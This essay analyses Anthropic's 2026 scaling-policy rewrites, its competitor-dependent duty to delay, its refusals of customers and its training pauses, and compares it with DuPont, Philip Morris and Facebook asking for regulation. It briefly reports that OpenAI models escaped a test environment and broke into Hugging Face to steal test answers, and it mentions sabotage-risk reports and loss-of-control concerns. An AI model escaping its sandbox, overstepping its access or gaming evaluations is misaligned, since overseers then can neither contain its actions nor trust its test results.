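Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a fuller explanation. He is an interested party, as an Anthropic employee and the husband of Daniela Amodei. In his view, the original safeguards were based on what would make risk low, without regard to whether the company could achieve them. Protecting models from state-backed thieves would have required a pause of perhaps years, or limits on deployment with much the same effect, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of needing that protection within two years. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold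 would have had such serious consequences that staff were under pressure to conclude that it had not.

Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable targets work better. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic much harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, because that goal required many departments to cooperate and the policy gave them a reason to. He also doubts that any frontier company would pause for long because of a voluntary document. He argues that a company that stopped alone would look alarmist and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire.

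Karnofsky's argument about cost, unlike his argument about distorted judgement, depends on the company's size. He wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain", and by that test delay becomes harder to justify as sales grow, as the economic models predict.

Events in the weeks before the rewrite support both Karnofsky and his critics. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Critics can fairly object that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models approached it. However, Anthropic was probably not trying to escape scrutiny, because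 it had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered similar ground to the case the old policy would have required.

### Was it a broken promise?

Several critics in the AI safety community called the change a betrayal. They argued that people had relied on the pause commitment, some when choosing where to work, and had not expected ordinary revisions to remove the policy's central mechanism. One objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can rewrite the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He noted that the policy had always allowed revisions and contained an exception for competitors, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

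Williams and Freund, writing for the research institute GovAI, reached a mixed verdict on the change. They disliked it at first, because a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and a report admitting unacceptable risk would attract less attention. They also worried that the 11 other companies with similar policies would use Anthropic's example to weaken theirs. After closer study they became more favourable. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep.

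They also identify what is probably the most important change, the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if a competitor proved careless. Under the new policy it begins with looser safeguards and adopts stricter ones if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would give the same result if everyone knew exactly how careful each company was. In practice companies know little about one another's safeguards, so the starting point often decides the outcome, and it now favours going ahead.

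Critics who say Anthropic broke a promise therefore have a stronger case about what it let people believe than about what it wrote. What people believed matters more for its credibility, because those who trusted the first policy now have reason to trust the third less, even if they accept every argument for the change.

Version 3.0 did add obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to find them. This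 is some evidence that goals without penalties can achieve something, contrary to what the old policy's supporters had feared, though Anthropic set the goal and judged its own success.

Some constraints now come from outside the company. Anthropic has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which a developer should proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. But each company largely defines "acceptable" for itself, so the code does not restore the old commitment.

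### The duty to delay when ahead

Under the current policy, the company's strictest duty depends on its market position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and appears to have still been the latest version in mid-November. Appendix A lists three commitments related to competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

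| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
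| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment in the first row formalizes Amodei's claim that a company with speed to spare can slow down. It doesn't depend on other companies doing the same, but it lasts only as long as Anthropic's lead. Suppose Anthropic is four months ahead and needs six months to show that a model is safe. It has to wait at first, but after three months a competitor is only one month behind. If Anthropic no longer considers its lead significant, it no longer has to wait, even though half of the safety work is unfinished.

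The appendix does not define "soon" or "significant", and Anthropic itself judges whether it is in the lead. A company that wanted to release its model would have an incentive to overestimate its competitors' progress, and outsiders could not easily prove it wrong because that progress is partly secret. The phrase "clear evidence" also favours release, because a company unsure whether it leads has no duty to wait.

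None of the three rows requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive, which is perhaps the most likely situation. Anthropic promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and version 3.1 clarified that it remains free to pause in those cases. Karnofsky described the appendix as a signal of intentions, not as a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem. He did not want to promise a costly pause that might depend on facts about competitors that Anthropic could not check.

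The policy gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers that Anthropic's share structure does not. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve each Risk Report. If they decide to go ahead largely because other companies pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review and to approve or reject the reviewers. These powers are less secure than the trust's votes because the board can change the policy after consulting the trust.

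### Crossing the threshold

The appendix stopped being hypothetical in autumn 2026. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress, so that two years of normal progress happen in one. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies the effective scale of AI systems by nine each year, with a factor of three from more compute and another factor of three from better algorithms. Doubled progress would multiply it by 81.

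Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. The July revision specified that steady overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. The company said that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and that steady progress may simply continue. The reason is coherent, but the change made the threshold harder to cross a week before 15 July, the date the company's August Risk Report covered.

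METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the company's private figures, which in the policy's example would multiply effective scale by about 76 instead of 81. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic did not have to allow a review this thorough, since the policy requires one only for highly capable models.

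On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A securities filing was an odd place to reveal this for a company that had promised more transparency in exchange for fewer commitments, although the law gave it good reason to tell investors.

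Even so, the duty to delay probably does not apply, because Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Amodei describes the American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. If that is right, the company's strictest written duty will have no effect at the stage it was written for.

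### Rivals' policies and outside ratings

Market leadership probably does not explain why Anthropic made its commitments conditional, because companies in other positions did so too. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy used much the same idea a year later.

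OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when its products were far more widely used than Anthropic's. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter in some respects than Anthropic's 2024 exception.

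All three companies therefore adopted conditional restraint within about 18 months, whatever their place in the market. Close competition explains this better than leadership does. The pattern also counts against the strongest version of the race to the top, in which Anthropic's firmer promises should have led the others to strengthen theirs, because by 2026 Anthropic's policy had become more like theirs. But neither rival's 2025 document had an equivalent of the first row of Appendix A, so Anthropic is unusual in accepting an extra duty for a leader, even though it can easily avoid that duty.

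Anthropic's outside ratings have fallen less than its critics might expect. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 because version 2.0 of the company's policy replaced some precise thresholds with vaguer ones. In July 2025, using a different scale, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, has an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies on a wider range of practices.

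| FLI grade | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |

Anthropic had the highest score in all three editions, but its competitors improved faster. This is consistent with a race to the top, but regulation was also pushing every company to publish more, and FLI changed its criteria between editions. A high rank also shows only relative performance, and in July 2025 no company received better than a D for its plans to keep control of highly advanced AI. All of these ratings predate version 3.0, so they don't show how the experts would judge it.

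### Refusing customers

Beyond its written commitments, a company's decisions show what it is willing to lose. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 by listing such decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) responds that the company sometimes does the right thing at substantial cost and at other times deeply disappoints him. A chief executive's own list will naturally favour the decisions that reflect well on the company, so each one needs comparing with what a purely commercial firm would have done.

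In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half owned by Chinese entities, even those based elsewhere. Amodei put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic was then earning about $5 billion a year, so losing $300 million would have cut its sales by 6%. The law did not require this, but a commercial firm might have done the same to stop Chinese developers from training competing models on Claude's answers, or to please politicians in Washington. The decision also fits Amodei's longstanding view that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is as much a reason to stay ahead as a reason for caution.

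The dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain by commercial motives. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their defence work, and Amodei refused again. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

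Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law, so the early rulings protected Anthropic only in part.

Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, less than 2% of its annual revenue at the time, but executives told the court that the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in 2026. But revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store soon after the refusal, so defying the Pentagon seems to have attracted customers, even though Anthropic lost the Pentagon as one.

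Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused. OpenAI's choice gives some idea of what a more commercial firm would have done. It reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had accepted the principle of any lawful use. Anthropic's refusal is the clearest costly signal in its record, because the company knew the penalty in advance and a competitor was ready to take its place. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose money over how a customer uses its models, but not that it will let a competitor overtake it, which restraint at the frontier would require.

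### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company limited access to a few dozen organisations that build or defend important software, and gave them up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Constantin reports that, according to Amodei, the company held Mythos back for four months.

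Anthropic has not said how much it lost in sales. A general release would have been tempting, since its model was more capable than any its competitors were selling. This was the closest Anthropic had come to having the kind of lead that, under its theory, would allow a company to wait.

But a commercial firm would also have had reasons to hesitate. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals or banks, Anthropic might have faced lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its business customers. Many of the first organisations with access were large companies that could become paying users. The announcement also advertised the model's power, much as OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had in 2019. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI limited a cybersecurity version of its own model to vetted users. It may have been following Anthropic's example or responding to the same risks. A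 four-month wait is probably longer than profit alone would justify, but it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than the Pentagon dispute.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused training in the summer of 2026 after safety incidents involving their models, so the pauses are weak evidence of how a safety-focused firm differs from its main rival. Any company has practical reasons to stop and investigate when something goes wrong, and it falls less far behind if its closest competitor has stopped too.

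Anthropic's next delay affected pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company postponed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He added that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

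If the leading companies are three months apart, a six-week delay is nearly half of the gap. By CA23's estimate, the delay could be longer than Anthropic's whole lead. Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, so if the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $800 million in sales. The loss would be larger if customers switched to a competitor during the delay and did not return.

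A company interested only in profit might also have waited, because a stolen model could destroy much of the company's value and buying compute at short notice had just contributed to a quarterly loss at Anthropic. Outsiders also cannot check the original schedule, so an ordinary delay could easily be described as caution. Amodei revealed the delay in an essay calling for legislation, where an example of sacrifice helped his case. If his account is accurate, though, the delay is more impressive because Anthropic chose to wait while OpenAI was catching up, whereas the race to the top predicts more caution as a lead grows.

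Amodei announced two further measures in the same essay. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. He calls this experimental and a small first step, which is fair, since two weeks is about 8% of a six-month development cycle. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused general releases of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause may hurt Anthropic little at first, because the system card for Mythos 5.2 was only three weeks old and a company loses little by holding back its next model while its latest is still new. It will hurt more if a competitor releases something better.

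Appendix A required none of these steps. In late 2026, nine months after it removed the implied promise to pause, Anthropic was exercising more unilateral restraint than its written policy required. Amodei hopes to formalise the new measures over time. Until he does, Anthropic can abandon them without having to revise its policy or explain the change to its trustees.

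## Earlier market leaders that asked for limits on their own industry

DuPont, Philip Morris and Facebook each led a market when they asked governments to regulate it, and each stood to gain from the rules it wanted. Yandle calls supporters of regulation who stand to gain from it "bootleggers". Whether the rules also served the public is clearest in DuPont's case.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

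Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont responded by helping to pay for research, promising to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat, and asking Congress and regulators to wait two or three years. The company warned that industries connected to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

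The first limits on CFCs hurt DuPont's business. Consumer goods companies began to drop CFC sprays in 1975, and the US government then banned most of them. European governments didn't follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. These producers had more factories than they needed, and for over a decade they could not raise prices faster than inflation. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organise a trade association to resist them. It also stopped funding research into substitutes, because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained on sale.

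In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. DuPont's internal assessment recommended only holding production at its existing level, while EPA officials said that stopping chlorine from building up would require an immediate cut of 85%. DuPont also wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, rather than the ten the EPA wanted.

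The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required governments to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont supported it partly because it expected harsher American rules otherwise. That threat was real because the environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA and won a settlement that set a deadline for a decision on domestic limits, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, although the treaty required only a 50% cut. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week.

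Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont had already worked out the finances two years earlier. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs and to face less competition. At five times the price, a company could sell two-thirds less and still increase its revenue by two-thirds, though its costs would rise too. Only governments could create that market, by removing the cheaper CFCs from sale.

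Historians disagree about how far along the substitutes were. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. Grist (2011) quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who argues that the advances that made substitutes viable all came after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half. Both can be right, because DuPont could have known how to make the chemical without being able to make it cheaply in large quantities. If Parson is right about the timing, DuPont was in a promising position in 1986 but had no finished product, and the treaty gave it a reason to develop one.

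The timing suggests that evidence and profit each explain part of DuPont's change in position. DuPont opposed new limits in 1980, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16% loss of ozone, but began to support limits in 1986, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the ozone hole. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it simply followed the science. The scientific panel's findings do explain why DuPont went further in March 1988, but DuPont's managers also knew that those findings would soon bring stricter rules.

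In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1991 DuPont urged the EPA to move even faster. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the Montreal Protocol has halted 99% of the world's production of chemicals that destroy ozone. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, calls it a "best-case scenario" for CFC producers. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries.

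DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs, and electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards instead of waiting for DuPont's replacement. Congress also restricted HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to ozone and that DuPont hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand.

DuPont wanted limits on CFCs, its older product, but opposed them on HCFCs, the newer one. Its spokesman told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Chemours, which took over this business when DuPont spun it off in 2015, seems to have taken a similar position on its own newer products. The Intercept (2018) reports that Chemours sought the EPA's help in 2017 to promote its latest coolants and hold off greener alternatives.

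### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of America's cigarettes when Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate them in June 2009. The company had fought the FDA's 1996 attempt to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency lacked the authority. In 2001 Philip Morris asked for a law designed specifically for cigarettes, which would set common standards without banning them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) describes the resulting bill as a compromise between what public health groups and the tobacco industry wanted.

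The law restricted advertising, required larger warnings and let the FDA order companies to remove harmful ingredients. But *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists many concessions to the industry. The FDA cannot ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero. Products on sale by 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA approval, which most genuinely new products would need. The law banned many flavours but exempted menthol, and it gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's advisory committee.

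Philip Morris also wanted a better reputation. A lawyer for Altria, its parent company, said supporting the bill would confirm it as the country's "most responsible" cigarette maker, according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. The company's market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe (UCSF, 2005).

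Rivals saw a more direct benefit to Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro. In the same Convenience Store News article, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the bill the most anti-competitive that Congress had passed in decades. Oneindia (2007) reported that some critics named it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", and an analyst explained that Reynolds did not want market shares frozen while Camel had only 10%. Reynolds, Lorillard and other manufacturers sued to overturn parts of the law within three months of its passage, according to *RJR, Other Tobacco Companies Go To Court to Evade Regulation by FDA* (Myers, 2009).

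They argued that a famous brand can survive without advertising but a small one cannot. *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry* (Mirza, 2019) tested this argument with data from 64 countries between 2001 and 2017. In countries that adopted their first advertising ban in this period, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, rose by about 600 points on its 10,000-point scale, or 13% of the average. Mirza found this effect only in developing countries. The index began to rise there only after the bans, which makes it less likely that the markets were already changing for other reasons.

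People could judge whether cigarettes needed regulating without trusting Philip Morris. In 2006 a federal judge found that it and other tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by deceiving the public, and an appeals court upheld the ruling three weeks before Congress passed the bill. Public health groups supported the law anyway, because they had decades of medical evidence of their own. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, an independent scientific body, concluded that only stronger federal regulation would bring large and lasting reductions in smoking.

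That evidence of how deadly cigarettes were could not show that this compromise was the best available. Glantz and colleagues thought health groups had settled for too little, and pointed to an earlier bargain. In 1970 the industry accepted the removal of cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages, which had influenced people more than the advertisements did. The apparent sacrifice helped cigarette companies, which moved their marketing elsewhere.

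Philip Morris's dominance did not visibly increase after 2009. In national surveys of smokers from 2002 to 2013, Marlboro's share stayed above 38%, with no clear break when the law took effect. Two rival brands grew, Newport from 7.2% to 10.9% and the cheaper Pall Mall from 1.7% to 8.9%, probably helped by a tax rise that made smokers more careful about price. *Mapping of US tobacco industry* shows that five companies held 95% of the cigarette market in 2022, but the market was already highly concentrated before the law. Marlboro's continued lead is consistent with its rivals' fear that the law would protect it, but the lead had been just as stable before.

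Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports that 42% of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9% in 2025. The rate was about 21% in 2009, so most of the decline in percentage points came before the law. Stobbe attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes.

The exemption for menthol may have slowed the decline in menthol consumption. *Assessment of Menthol and Nonmenthol Cigarette Consumption in the US* found that consumption of nonmenthol cigarettes fell by 53% between 2000 and 2018, while consumption of menthol cigarettes fell by only 26%. But the period began nine years before the law, and the law did not ban nonmenthol cigarettes either, so the exemption cannot explain the whole difference. Manufacturers also protected their income by raising prices. From 2015 to 2021, the number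 of packs sold fell by 27% but dollar sales fell by only 6%, according to *Trends in Annual Sales and Pack Price of Cigarettes in the US*.

The most serious challenge to the cigarette companies came from electronic cigarettes, which faced few federal limits before 2020. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* (Levy, Thirlway and colleagues, 2023) describes how the independent company JUUL cut the cigarette companies' share of vaping sales in ordinary shops from 78% to 25% in less than a year. Altria responded by buying a large stake in JUUL. Levy and colleagues conclude that cigarette companies promote less harmful products when competitors force them to, and that rules that keep independent firms out could slow the decline in smoking. On this view, the FDA's approval requirement for new products could protect cigarettes, the most dangerous product on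 the market, from competition.

### Facebook's request for new internet rules

Facebook had about 2.4 billion monthly users in early 2019 and took roughly a fifth of US digital advertising spending, second to Google. That March its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the *Washington Post* asking governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and moving data between services. He wanted more countries to adopt privacy laws like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union had begun to enforce in May 2018.

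The request came a year after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Common rules would have spared Facebook from complying with different laws in every country and from taking the blame for every decision about what people could post. Facebook had already paid to comply with the GDPR in Europe, and Zuckerberg had acknowledged to Congress in 2018 that a large company can follow new rules more easily than a start-up can. Earlier in March 2019, the *Observer* had reported on leaked documents that described Facebook's lobbying against privacy laws around the world, including the GDPR.

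Studies of the GDPR support Zuckerberg's point about size, at least in the short term. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, and the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

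In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern across more than 110,000 websites. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less. A firm with half of a market would see its share rise to 54% of a smaller market if its sales fell by 5% and its rivals' fell by 20%.

New firms may suffer most. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been worthless or handled data carelessly, so the public may have lost less than the count suggests. The GDPR also gave people more control over their data, a benefit that these measures of competition don't include.

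Regulation is only one reason markets become concentrated. *Innovation concentration in knowledge network* suggests that stricter rules on entry and weak enforcement of competition law may both have contributed to rising concentration in the United States.

The evidence of harm from social media was also less settled than for CFCs or cigarettes. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Americans to stay off Facebook for four weeks. The participants became slightly happier and less politically polarised, but knew less about the news. Results like these could justify some regulation, but they don't show what kind.

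When Facebook published proposals on online content in February 2020, Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, dismissed them as too slow and too weak. In 2022, the EU passed two laws that impose the heaviest duties on the largest platforms. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, had asked for rules that everyone would follow, but it objected to rules aimed at companies like itself. It went to court to keep two of its services out of the stricter regime, and when the EU fined it €200 million in 2025, it accused the European Commission of trying to handicap successful American companies.

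### What made a request useful

| | DuPont | Philip Morris | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence of harm | Strong by 1988 | Overwhelming | Mixed |
| Binding rules | A treaty that governments later tightened | A law that rules out a ban | Binding laws, but few details |
| Burden on competitors | Heaviest for small producers | Feared by smaller rivals | Heavier for small firms, under the GDPR |
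| Action before the law required it | Announced a full phase-out | Went on selling cigarettes | Published an archive of political advertisements |

Independent evidence helped most in telling useful requests from self-serving ones, because governments could act on it without trusting the company. They could also use it to decide how far the limits should go. If governments had relied on DuPont, they would have done little until 1986 and then only frozen production. A leader's support is therefore more useful as a sign that opposition has weakened than as a guide to how strict the rules should be.

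Whether a rule burdens all firms equally is a poorer test of its worth than it seems. The Montreal Protocol, the most successful of these rules, favoured large producers and still left the world better off. Instead of rejecting every rule that helps a leader, a government can take back some of the leader's gain, as Congress did with its windfall tax, or exempt small firms where they pose little danger.

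All three companies asked for binding rules, but it also matters whether governments can later make those rules stricter than the company wanted. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol within three years, whereas the law Philip Morris obtained forbids the FDA from taking the two steps that would most threaten the company's business.

DuPont's early promise to stop making CFCs was weak evidence of good motives, since the company expected stricter rules and hoped to sell the substitutes. The promise was still useful because the head of the EPA took it as a sign that alternatives would soon be available, and because by making it DuPont warned customers to prepare. A company that acts first can show that a limit is practical, even if it cannot prove that its motives are good.

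Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly. They are famous partly because the companies asked for rules and eventually got some, so they leave out leaders whose requests governments ignored. A pattern is also easy to find when comparing only three companies on four features. All three were large American companies with profitable businesses to protect, and none was founded to reduce the danger of its own product.

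The comparison with AI is also imperfect. DuPont gave up its existing product to sell a new one, whereas a freeze on new frontier models would leave the existing ones on sale, much as the tobacco law did for cigarettes already on the market in 2007. The freeze would protect whichever company was selling the best model at the time. Such protection could be harmful in tobacco because some of the newer products were safer. But the newest AI models are likely to be the most dangerous, so a freeze is easier to defend even when the leader profits from it.

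## How a leader's calls to slow AI were made and received

Anthropic began asking for limits on its own industry before it led the market, and its requests grew stronger as its market position improved. Most of the stronger requests were conditional, which is the main reason people disagree about their value.

### From publishing safety plans to slowing down

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe and let the state sue those that did not. Anthropic opposed the early version, obtained amendments, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes this as waffling. The governor vetoed the bill.

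The next year Anthropic supported SB 53, a milder California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. In October 2025 Anthropic said it had proposed an early version of the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue under $500 million. Its own revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, too high for it to benefit from the exemption. But the law required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy.

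On 4 June 2026, three days after filing confidentially to list its shares, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if companies could verify one another's conduct and other developers near the frontier did the same. A meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms. Anthropic thought a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change who was in front.

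Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regulating frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside experts would test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The rules would burden whichever company had the next powerful model, often Anthropic. But a company with an approved model already on sale could survive a long test more easily than a challenger with nothing to sell in the meantime.

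On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down. The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. Dario Amodei signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

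In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models. Amodei proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed unilaterally to only one, giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. The other two steps were an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, followed by an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could legally discuss safety.

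Amodei's November essay called for legislation, including a requirement that developers wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, whereas Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

| Request | What Anthropic would do alone | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | Nothing new | Large developers that did not already publish safety plans |
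| Verified pause (June 2026) | Nothing | Frontier developers, and customers waiting for better models |
| Testing modelled on aviation (June 2026) | Nothing until a law passed | Developers of the most capable new models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing | Governments, which would help build the tools |
| Evaluators inside companies (September 2026) | Admit them | Anthropic, until others followed |
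| Agreed limits under an antitrust waiver (September 2026) | Nothing | Frontier developers and their customers |
| Compulsory wait (November 2026) | Wait 14 days | Developers whose AI speeds up their research most |

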